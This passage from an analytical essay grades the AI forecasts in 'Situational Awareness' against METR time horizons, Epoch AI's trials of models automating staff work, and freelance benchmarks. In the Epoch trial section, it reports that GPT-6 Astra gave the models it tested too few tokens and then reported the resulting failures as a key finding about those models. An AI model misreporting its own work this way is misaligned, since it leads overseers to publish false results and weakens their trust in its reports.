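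For algorithmic efficiency, he multiplied cautious estimates for better optimisers (1.5x), mixture-of-experts designs (2x) and better data (1.2x) to get about 3.5x, and optimistic ones to get about 10x. He spread these gains over "15 months since GPT-4" to get 0.4–0.8 OOM a year, but GPT-4 had been out for 27 months. Over 27 months, the same multipliers give only 0.24–0.44 OOM a year, which is below the forecast. Fitted estimates of software progress, which put it at several-fold a year, are better evidence that the forecast for algorithms was about right or too low.

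He estimates that unhobbling adds 0.56 OOM a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9. He collected results published between June 2024 and May 2025, judged that training techniques typically gave gains of 2x to 5x and that scaffolds and tools gave another 1x to 3x when they worked, and then combined the typical effects. The midpoints of those ranges multiply to between 5.5x and 7x, or 0.7–0.8 OOM, so he must have applied some discount. He calls the conversion heuristic and unrigorous.

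The bigger problem is that some of the multiples don't measure compute. One of his examples is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where reinforcement learning alone raised the base model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 71.0%. He calls this a 4.5x jump, which is the ratio of the scores. A compute-equivalent gain would be the extra training compute a plain model needs to reach 71%. That would be about 70x on a curve where each OOM of compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four, and far more on a flatter curve. Another example is a saving in human labels, not compute. The 0.56 is an average of these unlike quantities, so its closeness to 0.5 is no evidence that unhobbling progressed at that rate.

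Two scorecards followed in 2026, and both deserve less weight because AI did much of the work. For the first, published in March, a forum user had Claude write the substantive analysis and Gemini criticise it. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (June 2026) estimates that AI generated more than 30% of its text, and Claude helped gather the evidence for each verdict. It grades growth in compute and algorithms as "on track", but it bases this on the 2025 audit, so it doesn't independently confirm the audit's finding. It doesn't grade unhobbling, and it leaves open whether AGI will arrive by 2027.

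### How long a task can models complete?

Researchers can also measure what agents do without converting it into compute. METR introduced one such measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt each task, and the average time of those who succeed is the task's length. METR then has each model attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

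A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works unattended for 27 hours, because models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Earlier growth was slower. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, and Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimates how it changed towards the end of that period:

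| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 (METR) | 196 days | 3.6x |
| 2024 (Greenblatt) | About 185 days | 3.9x |
| January to August 2025 (Greenblatt) | About 135 days | 6.5x |
| Reported in November 2026 (Kinniment and colleagues) | About 110 days | 10x |

At the latest rate, task length grows by 1 OOM a year. The essay's trend is also about 1 OOM a year, but in base effective compute. The two rates can't be compared directly, because nobody knows how many OOMs of compute it takes to increase task length tenfold.

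Increasing task length by the same multiple is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this difference can't account for the recent acceleration. If anything, it makes the growth since then more impressive.

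The growth rate is also more reliable than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by about as much as individuals differ from one another. The 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

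### Is the growth a one-off?

*METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, argues that if the faster growth came from labs raising reinforcement learning from a tiny share of compute to a large one, it should end once that share can't grow much further. The post put growth at about 10x a year and expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown hadn't come by November 2026. Perhaps reinforcement learning still had room to grow, or larger training runs took over as Epoch AI predicted, but the trend line can't distinguish between these explanations.

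Growth has also been smoother than the essay's word "step-changes" suggests. Greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning and successful large training runs might bring horizons of 8 hours by August 2025. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. He concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before but had included no very large jumps, even though several training runs were much bigger than GPT-4's. Nothing in this record looks like a sudden change from chatbot to agent, though an average over many tasks can hide sudden gains on some of them.

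### From agent to coworker

The time horizon is strong evidence for half of the essay's prediction. A model that can usually finish a day's programming by itself is an agent, and models of early 2023 were far from able to do that. But METR designs its tasks so that someone with little background can do them from the instructions alone. It compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, and says a professional who already knows the project would often be faster. Aschenbrenner complained that hobbled models were like an employee who arrived five minutes ago. METR's human testers are in the same position, so a long horizon doesn't show that a model can learn the background a colleague would have.

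The tasks also have answers that a program can check. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing new evaluations for AI models, and that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Designing evaluations is part of an AI researcher's job, so it tests the 2027 forecast more directly than most programming tasks do.

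Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on datacentres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new hire would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees. But Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every submission, and the criteria the models met may be the easy ones, so 65% isn't the share of the job that has been automated. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures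 as a key finding about the models, a false result that a human reviewer would have published if they had missed the error.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI repeated the trial in November with newer models, including these two, and again none met its standard for an employee. Both are at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, so the failures are not due to testing weak models. The trial is small, and a strict employer could always find fault. It also misses some progress, because Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 learned to do it acceptably most of the time, and now partly automates that work.

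These results bear on the prediction that models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026, which the June scorecard graded as on track. Under the scorecard, that grade changes to "wrong" if models still can't finish most representative entry-level office tasks by the end of 2026 without a human cleaning up afterwards. Epoch AI's trial doesn't meet this condition by itself, because Epoch's work isn't all entry-level, but it is some evidence that the condition will be met.

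Freelance work shows a similar trend. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges consider an AI's work on real freelance projects at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects at the benchmark's release, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The rate rose about sixfold, but clients would probably still reject the AI's work on more than four in five projects.

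The models of late 2026 are well past the expert chatbots Aschenbrenner feared but short of the coworkers he expected. They can carry out long, well-specified projects, though somebody still has to check the result whenever the work depends on judgement.

### Why these measures can't divide the credit

METR and Epoch AI test finished products, so their results don't isolate the causes of progress. A new model may have a bigger base, better data, more reinforcement learning and a different scaffold all at once, and METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model it tests. The Remote Labor Index has the same problem, because the newer models came with stronger scaffolding. The scaffold may not be the main cause of the higher scores there, since Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8 (8.3%) in the same round of tests. METR also found that Claude Code and Codex hardly improve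 on a plain loop, which suggests that most of the growth in time horizons comes from the models. But this finding doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

To separate them, a lab would have to apply its old and new post-training to both its old and new base models. Suppose the results were as follows (the numbers are invented, apart from the first and last, which match the record):

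| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| **Old base model** | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| **New base model** | 2 hours | 27 hours |

The new base model doubles the horizon with the old post-training and multiplies it by 4.5 with the new post-training. The new post-training multiplies the horizon by 6 on the old base and by 13.5 on the new one. The base model's share of the total gain in OOMs is therefore 21% if the analyst adds it first and 46% if the analyst adds it second. Outsiders normally see only the old model's 1-hour horizon and the new model's 27-hour horizon, which are compatible with almost any division of the gain.

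The causes are also starting to reinforce one another. Newsroom America mentions a November 2026 METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If an agent with good tools and reasoning training finds a more efficient way to pretrain the next model, the gain counts as algorithmic efficiency even though it depended on unhobbling.
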